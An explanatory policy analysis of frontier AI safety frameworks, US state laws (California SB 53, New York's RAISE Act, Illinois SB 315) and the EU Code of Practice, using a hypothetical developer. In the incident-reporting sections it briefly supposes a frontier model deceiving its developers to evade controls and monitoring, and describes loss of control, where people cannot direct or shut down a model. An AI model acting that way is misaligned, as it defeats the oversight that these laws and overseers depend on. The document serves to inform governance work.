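*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. But a company that combined the best practices its peers had already adopted would have scored 54%, so most of the twelve could have scored much higher without developing new practices.

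Their more serious criticism is that the commitments were often too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or to tell afterward whether it had kept them. But the scores measure only what companies wrote, so a developer with a weak framework could still be careful in practice.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) comes closer to testing conduct. It scored 16 companies on the AI safety and security promises they had made to the US government from July 2023 onward, using information the companies had made public. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, all scored at least 66%. The other ten scored 60% or less and averaged 40.7%.

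The forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep such commitments, so membership may have helped. But its six members were also among the largest AI developers and the first seven companies to sign, and early signatories generally scored higher. The study cannot easily separate these explanations. Because it relied on public information, it may have underrated companies that kept their promises without announcing it.

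Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of its own lapses. In October 2024, in an update log that Anthropic (2026) still maintains, it listed four ways in which it had fallen short in the policy's first year:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the test tasks for autonomous behavior that its policy specified, without first changing the policy.
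- It left out some basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, so the tests could have underestimated what the model could do.
- In one area, it did not design its tests to show that a model was still a set distance below the danger threshold. The policy required a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe. That is plausible for the three-day delay, but less certain for tests that may have underestimated a model. The company responded partly by relaxing the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse, and dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet measure it reliably. Both reasons are sensible, but a company that writes its own rules can respond to missing a requirement by removing it.

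### What the companies changed

Anthropic's change log makes its revisions easy to follow. Most of them tightened some commitments and loosened others.

| Revision | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Longer interval between tests; fewer fixed test methods | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programs |
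| OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | Possible release of a "critical risk" model if a rival has released a similar one | More attention to models that pursue unintended goals inside the company |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Strongest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | Regular Risk Reports and public safety goals |
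| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | | Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Company must disclose that it has made redactions |

Some of the looser terms reflect a narrower view of the danger. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic stopped promising that its security standard would protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who steals a model's weights. It argued that the biological threat at that level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible.

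OpenAI's 2025 revision went further. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. Under the revision, it said, OpenAI would release a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. The first change is smaller than it sounds because the original framework (OpenAI, 2023) applied the "medium" limit to the risk that remained after safeguards. The second matters more because it lets a competitor's decision lower OpenAI's standard.

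OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the revision focuses more sharply on the most important risks and sets stronger requirements for reducing them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version clearer and better organized but "totally inadequate", especially on models that pursue unintended goals. It argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because OpenAI had not said how confident it needed to be that its safeguards worked.

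Anthropic made its largest change to its framework in February 2026. Until then it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In version 3.0 it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. For models that could help create novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers protect model weights at roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. For its own models, it promises only to keep protections at least as strong as the ones it already has and to extend them to more kinds of misuse.

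Anthropic's reason was that a careful developer that paused alone might leave the world less safe, since developers with weaker safeguards would move ahead. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. It makes no such promise when several developers are close together and one of them is careless, although that is when the original promise would have mattered most, because waiting would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

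In return, Anthropic now discloses more. If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company will either keep it in place or report the change, which is close to the "comply or explain" approach. It also publishes safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself on them. One goal was to build an internal system that could match the combined efforts of everyone in its reward program at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met that goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

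The EU made a similar choice about climate transition plans when it repealed the duty to carry them out but kept the duty to disclose them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI, welcomes Anthropic's change with reservations. GovAI thinks it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. It also values the new reports, although they still rely mostly on self-reporting. It worries that other developers will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

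These revisions do not automatically change what the law can enforce. Both companies now have separate documents for legal compliance, and OpenAI (2026) published its version in May.

### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has reached a limit it set for itself. Version 3.4 gives two ways to cross it. One is that AI models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is that the company observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

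Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of earlier progress into one. If better algorithms and more computing power had together made AI development nine times more effective each year, crossing the threshold would require a roughly 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement in a single year.

Anthropic revised this definition twice within five months. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant the progress of AI as a whole, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed dramatically without AI tools. For example, if new ideas became harder to find and AI kept progress at its old pace by doing much of the research, Anthropic would not have crossed its threshold. The company said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

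METR, an outside nonprofit evaluator, soon questioned how Anthropic had applied the test. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data from the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review, though METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

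Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements can both be true, but the difference matters because version 3.4 requires a full outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Even then, crossing it does not by itself oblige the company to stop.

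Anthropic then did more than its policy clearly required. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei described the company's latest steps as voluntary. A weaker written commitment had not made Anthropic less cautious in this case, but outsiders could not have predicted from the policy that it would pause, and they have no obvious way to hold it to the pause.

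Companies have continued to make voluntary promises alongside the new laws. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). But Anthropic now argues in its policy that its industry-wide recommendations would be best implemented through third-party oversight of all relevant developers, possibly under national regulation. Amodei has proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. A law that applied to every frontier developer in a country would weaken the main excuse for lowering standards, that competitors will not wait, but it would not bind developers abroad.

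## What do California, New York and Illinois require of frontier AI developers?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A developer can still revise its framework, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their voluntary ones, but it has to comply with whichever version is in force. The laws' main weakness is that they apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 apparently used fewer.

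### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have regulated what developers do as well as what they disclose. According to an analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 1047 would have covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked its compliance, and a new state board would have updated the definition of a covered model.

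The penalties were also much larger. If a model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, its developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offense. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, the penalty for a first offense could have reached $20 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to a law that covered models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out "equally or even more dangerous" and that the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model and had no support from any analysis of how AI capabilities were developing.

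Newsom then asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. Their June 2025 report recommended an approach called "trust but verify". GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that companies have much of the technical expertise, so lawmakers trust them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can later use the evidence to write better rules. This account is sympathetic, since Cuéllar co-wrote it.

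In July 2025 Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to require disclosure of this kind. He credited the experts' recommendations in his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Lawmakers then cut the bill back to satisfy its opponents. They raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let developers send their assessments of internal risks to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. Anthropic supported the bill, while the industry groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it.

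The lawmakers also removed the independent audits, which would have done much of the verifying. Without them, the state mostly has to rely on whistleblowers and on documents that the developers write themselves.

### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A frontier developer is large if it had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. That total includes revenue from affiliates and from business unrelated to AI, so a small laboratory that belongs to a big company counts as large.

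Most of the law applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers need only publish a short report when they release a frontier model, report critical safety incidents, follow the whistleblower rules, and avoid misleading anyone about catastrophic risk.

### What a large developer must publish

The framework California requires must cover ten subjects. Some, such as danger thresholds and the protection of model weights, are also the core of the voluntary frameworks. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which reproduces the statute, also lists how the developer draws on national and international standards, uses outside evaluators, responds to incidents, and uses internal governance to make sure staff carry out the framework. The developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company.

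The law requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and the Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch". The duty to comply with the framework is stricter. If the framework required by law sets a deadline for tests, missing it by three days could be a violation even if the delay was not dangerous. Anthropic once missed a testing deadline by three days under its voluntary policy.

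Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and anything else it did to follow its framework.

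The leading developers already published most of this in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. SB 53 lets them use a system card as the transparency report. The Assembly committee pointed out that these cards vary widely in depth, which can make some models look safer than others just because their developers wrote more. SB 53 probably won't make the cards much more consistent, because it sets the minimum topics to cover but not the format or level of detail.

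### What goes to the state in confidence

A developer publishes a transparency report only when it releases a model, but it may use a powerful model internally for months before then, or never release it. A large developer must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

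The duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that does few assessments will have little to send. Developers are not entirely free to do few, because they must describe in their framework how they assess internal risks, and they must follow that framework.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

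- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to the weights of a frontier model, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to evade its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

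Only the last of these can happen without anyone being harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft unless someone got hurt as a result, and by then the state could do much less about it. Lawmakers narrowed the definition late in the process, along with making the other concessions.

Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review reports from developers. From January 2027, the office must give the governor and the legislature a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

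### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

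SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out many people who might notice a problem. They cover a safety researcher at the company, but not a contractor who runs tests for it or a salesperson who hears that it skipped a test. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reasonably believes they are reporting a violation of law, so the salesperson might be able to rely on that instead.

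The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold. The limit applies to each violation, so penalties for several failures could add up to more, but even the total would be small compared with what a company could earn by releasing a leading model a few weeks early. The publicity of a lawsuit by the Attorney General may deter developers more than the fine.

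### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the original text with one taken largely from California's SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

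California's and New York's laws define a frontier model, a large frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in the same way. The frameworks and transparency reports they require are nearly identical. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical, but New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject its framework must cover. New York could use those words to reject a vague framework that California would have to accept.

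New York is also stricter about reporting incidents. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The second trigger stops a company from delaying its report by prolonging its internal investigation.

A new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will receive these reports. Large developers must send it the same summaries of internal risk that they send to California, every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule.

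Every large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it every two years, or sooner if something material changes. A privately held developer has to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. If its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it has to name only those who own at least half. Large developers share the office's running costs. A developer that has not filed and paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This makes the filing a little like a license, though the office does not judge whether the developer is safe, and the fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day.

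The power of New York's office to make rules may matter more in the long run. The office can consider new reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring information about what happened after an incident, without new legislation. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power, though both offices can make regulations that let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard.

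New York's RAISE Act is weaker in one respect, since it has no section on whistleblowers. Its penalties for repeat offenders are higher, at up to $3 million for each violation after the first. Both states' penalties are worded to apply only to large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller developer that failed to report an incident.

### Illinois and the annual audit

The Illinois senate approved SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that it closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York, and protects whistleblowers,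 as in California. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it also creates confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The new element is the yearly independent audit, which law firms describe differently. Morrison Foerster refers to safety audits of frontier models, while Levi and colleagues describe an audit of the developer's compliance with the act. A compliance auditor doesn't have to test whether a model is dangerous or decide whether the company's thresholds are sensible, just as the accountants who check a company's emissions figures don't say whether it emits too much. But a compliance auditor could catch a skipped test like Larkmoor's.

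California may be moving in the same direction. de Boer reports in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that the state has created a system for certifying independent AI auditors, with a full registry due by January 2029. The state does not yet require anyone to audit a model. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

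| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Framework | Publish and comply | Publish and comply, described "in detail" | Publish and comply |
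| Transparency report at release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main addition | Yearly state review of who is covered | Ownership filing, fees, and an office that can add reporting rules | Yearly independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

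The Illinois dates come from Wilson Sonsini and the penalties from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". That seems fair in practice, since a developer will probably follow the strictest version of each rule everywhere rather than write three frameworks or withhold its models from three large states.

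### One developer, two models

Larkmoor, the hypothetical developer that skipped a test, had $600 million in revenue in 2027. In January 2028, when all three laws are fully in force, it starts training its first frontier model, which will take 2 × 10^26 operations. It also trains a separate, cheaper model using 6 × 10^25 operations. It releases both on 1 June 2028 in all three states.

The larger model makes Larkmoor a large frontier developer as soon as training begins. It then owes the following documents:

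- **Framework.** Larkmoor publishes this on its own website. California and New York give newly covered developers no grace period, so it is due in January 2028, when training starts. The Illinois duty also begins that month. One document can satisfy all three states. In California and New York, Larkmoor must review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.
- **Disclosure statement.** This goes to the New York office, with Larkmoor's share of the office's costs. It is due before Larkmoor does anything with the larger model in New York, so by 1 June 2028 at the latest.
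- **Transparency report.** Larkmoor publishes this on its website by 1 June 2028, and a single system card can cover all three states.
- **Summaries of internal risk.** These go to California's Office of Emergency Services and the New York office every three months, unless a different schedule applies. The Illinois law follows the same template, so Larkmoor should expect a similar duty there.
- **Audit report.** Only Illinois requires this, once a year from 2028. Larkmoor must publish a redacted copy and send the report to two state offices within 30 days.

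Larkmoor also has to report any critical safety incident. Suppose its staff discover at noon on 7 August that the larger model has been deceiving them to get around their monitoring, and that this clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. Larkmoor must report the incident to New York and Illinois by noon on 10 August, and to California by 22 August.

Larkmoor has no obligations for the smaller model because it is not a frontier model. Larkmoor doesn't have to cover it in its framework or publish a transparency report for it. California encourages Larkmoor to report any incident the smaller model causes but does not require it to. All of this is true even if the smaller model is as capable as the larger one. If Larkmoor had trained only the smaller model, Larkmoor would not be a frontier developer, and none of the three laws would apply to it.

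### Is 10^26 the right threshold?

Until recently, this gap could have seemed minor, because the most capable models also seemed to need the most computing power. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, added that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high.

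The state laws count pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which it learns to solve problems and behave as its developer wants. Davis Polk (2025) confirms this for California, and New York's text uses the same formula. If Kaplan's figure covered only pretraining, the models could still be above the legal threshold. But the figure includes the later stages too, according to a clarification on social media that *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites. Most of the year's new Claude models therefore appear to fall outside the laws.

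The first complication is that developers often build a new version of a model by training an old one further, and the laws add up all of that computing. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and later updates it twice, using 3 × 10^25 each time. The first update brings the total to 8 × 10^25. The second brings it to 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model even though no single round of training reached the threshold. Some of Anthropic's models could be covered this way if its figures leave out the computing used to train earlier versions.

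The second complication is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Larkmoor could train its smaller model on the outputs of its larger one, and the smaller model might then gain many of the same abilities. The laws mention the computing used for the original training run and for later changes to an existing model, but not the computing used to train a separate teacher model, so on a natural reading the teacher's computing does not count. A developer could train one very large model, keep it in-house, and release only smaller models distilled from it, without having to publish a transparency report for any of them. The larger model would still be subject to the framework and the reports on internal risk.

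Anthropic almost certainly remains a large frontier developer, since the definition covers anyone who has ever trained a frontier model. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, points out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. The company therefore still has to maintain a framework and protect whistleblowers. But it probably has no legal duty to publish a risk assessment for models below the threshold or to apply its framework to them. It publishes system cards anyway, as it did before SB 53, but the state laws would allow it to write less about the smaller models.

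The gap is more serious for a company that never crosses the threshold. Nesov guesses that recent improvements in training methods let developers get the same results with about a third of the computing power. If so, a competitor could use about 8 × 10^25 operations to match a model that originally took 2.5 × 10^26. Even with $10 billion in revenue, that competitor would have no duties under any of the three laws and would not have to report a catastrophe caused by its model.

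When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law based on size could miss dangerous smaller models, but a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold. The Assembly committee also wrote that more efficient training could reduce the computing needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update which developers the law covers. The final version instead requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions each year and recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature acts on them. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

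*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the department to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria explain much of the appeal of a computing threshold, because a developer can estimate before training how much computing a model will take but can't be sure how capable it will be. Outsiders can't easily verify how much computing a developer used. Nesov had guessed that one family of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 operations and revised the estimate down sharply after Anthropic's disclosure. If informed outsiders can be that far off, a state would have trouble noticing that a developer had wrongly declared itself exempt.

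Measures other than computing power also have problems. Kaplan was writing about pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers use it to set common limits on how fast they advance. Pretraining loss tracks ability more closely than computing power does, but it would be an incomplete legal test because it leaves out what a model learns through reinforcement learning.

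The simplest fix would be to lower the computing threshold. The EU's default is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and its regulators can also consider other factors, such as a model's capabilities and number of users. A threshold of 10^25 would cover Larkmoor's smaller model. It would also cover more small companies, but the $500 million revenue test already exempts them from most of the duties. Lawmakers would still have to lower the number again as training became more efficient. A more durable option would be to keep the computing test for deciding which developers the law covers, then require those with large revenues to report on any model about as capable as their best one. That would be harder to verify, but it would stop a developer from avoiding a transparency report by training a powerful model with less computing.

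## How does the EU Code of Practice tie safety frameworks to the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, but gives little detail on how. The Code of Practice supplies it. A developer that signs the Code promises to write a safety framework, follow it and share it with the European Commission. It can then use its adherence to the Code to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. By early December it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

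### The duties behind the Code

The AI Act sets basic duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data, for developers of all general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 55 adds four duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The developer must test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity.

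The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The Act has no revenue test. Larkmoor's smaller model, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, is above the EU's threshold, though none of the three state laws covers it. Under the Act's preamble, computing used to generate synthetic training data also counts. A developer that distills a small model from a large one should therefore include the computing used to produce the large model's outputs, though apparently not the computing used to train the large model.

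These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as a grace period for developers to work with the AI Office. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

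The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned, although the EU was loosening other rules at the time, including the CSRD. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, had taken effect on 27 July. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that it delayed the separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

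### What a signature is worth

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models have systemic risk.

A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance would give them (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). It also said that its enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they adhere to the Code (*AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025). Signatories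 are not immune from enforcement, however, because the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A developer that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show the Commission by other means that it meets them. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such developers compare their own measures with the Code's and explain any gaps, and warns that they may get more requests for information. This resembles comply or explain but allows less freedom, since a developer outside the Code must still assess risk and can only explain why it does so differently.

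### From framework to release

Suppose Larkmoor signs the Code and wants to release its smaller model in Europe. It must finish a framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before the release. Much of the content is similar to what SB 53 requires, including risk thresholds, the safeguards for each threshold and the people responsible. METR (2025) compared the two texts and interprets the Code as requiring a framework to describe how the developer will carry out each later step, from identifying risks to securing the model.

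The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also requires Larkmoor to estimate when it will have a model that crosses the next threshold above those its models have already reached, and to justify the estimate. At least once a year, Larkmoor must review whether its framework is still adequate and record any failures to follow it, with reasons. Anthropic voluntarily published a list of such failures in 2024.

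Larkmoor then identifies the model's risks. Every signatory must assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, in which a model is used to distort many people's beliefs or behavior.

A company that signs the Code must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for each risk it finds. California's definition of catastrophic risk has no direct equivalent of harmful manipulation.

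Larkmoor next analyzes each risk. For biological weapons, it might review the research on how hard they are to make, test how much its model helps, and work out how someone could use the model's answers to carry out an attack. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate", so two signatories' results may be hard to compare.

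Larkmoor must use these results to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four required risks, it sets measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must allow a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model or someone gets around its safeguards. The Code does not set the size of the margin, which is understandable given that Anthropic dropped its own fixed margin because nobody could measure it reliably.

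If the risk is unacceptable, Larkmoor may not continue to develop, release or use the model until it has added safeguards and assessed the risk again. Unlike OpenAI's framework, this part of the Code makes no exception for a developer whose competitors have already released something equally dangerous. But Larkmoor writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could try to include such an exception in them. The AI Office would then have to decide whether Larkmoor's justification was good enough.

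The Code also closes the loophole that lets Larkmoor avoid a test in California by amending its own framework. Signatories must run state-of-the-art tests and complete a full risk assessment before they release a model, whatever their own framework says. They can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate, and they face lighter requirements for a model that is about as safe as one they have already assessed.

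The Code leaves the choice of safeguards mostly to the developer. Larkmoor could filter dangerous material out of the training data, block harmful requests or give access only to vetted users, as long as the measures withstand attempts to defeat them. Larkmoor must also say which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. A model is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one.

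### The Model Report and outside evaluators

Larkmoor explains its decision in a Model Report, which it must give the AI Office by the time it releases the model. It can have up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The full report is much more detailed than the transparency report that California requires. It must include all test results relevant to the model's systemic risks, at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months. Larkmoor must also state the conditions under which its argument for releasing the model would no longer hold. That could help the office notice later that circumstances have changed.

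Independent evaluators must test the model before release, unless it is about as safe as an earlier model or Larkmoor has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, Larkmoor must give an adequate number of outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow its rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. The auditor that Illinois requires examines the company's compliance rather than the model.

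If something goes wrong, the Code's deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Serious incident | Deadline after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

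Unlike SB 53, the Code requires a developer to report stolen weights even if nobody gets hurt.

The Act's wording is less clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. OpenAI reported one of its incidents in 2026 but not another, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may read the reporting duty narrowly. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the first incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

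### What the public sees

Most of this information goes only to the regulator:

| Document | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text, within five business days of completion | Summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | Full text | Summary, on the same condition |
| Incident reports | Yes | No duty to publish |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Any available, with the Model Report | If the evaluators publish them |

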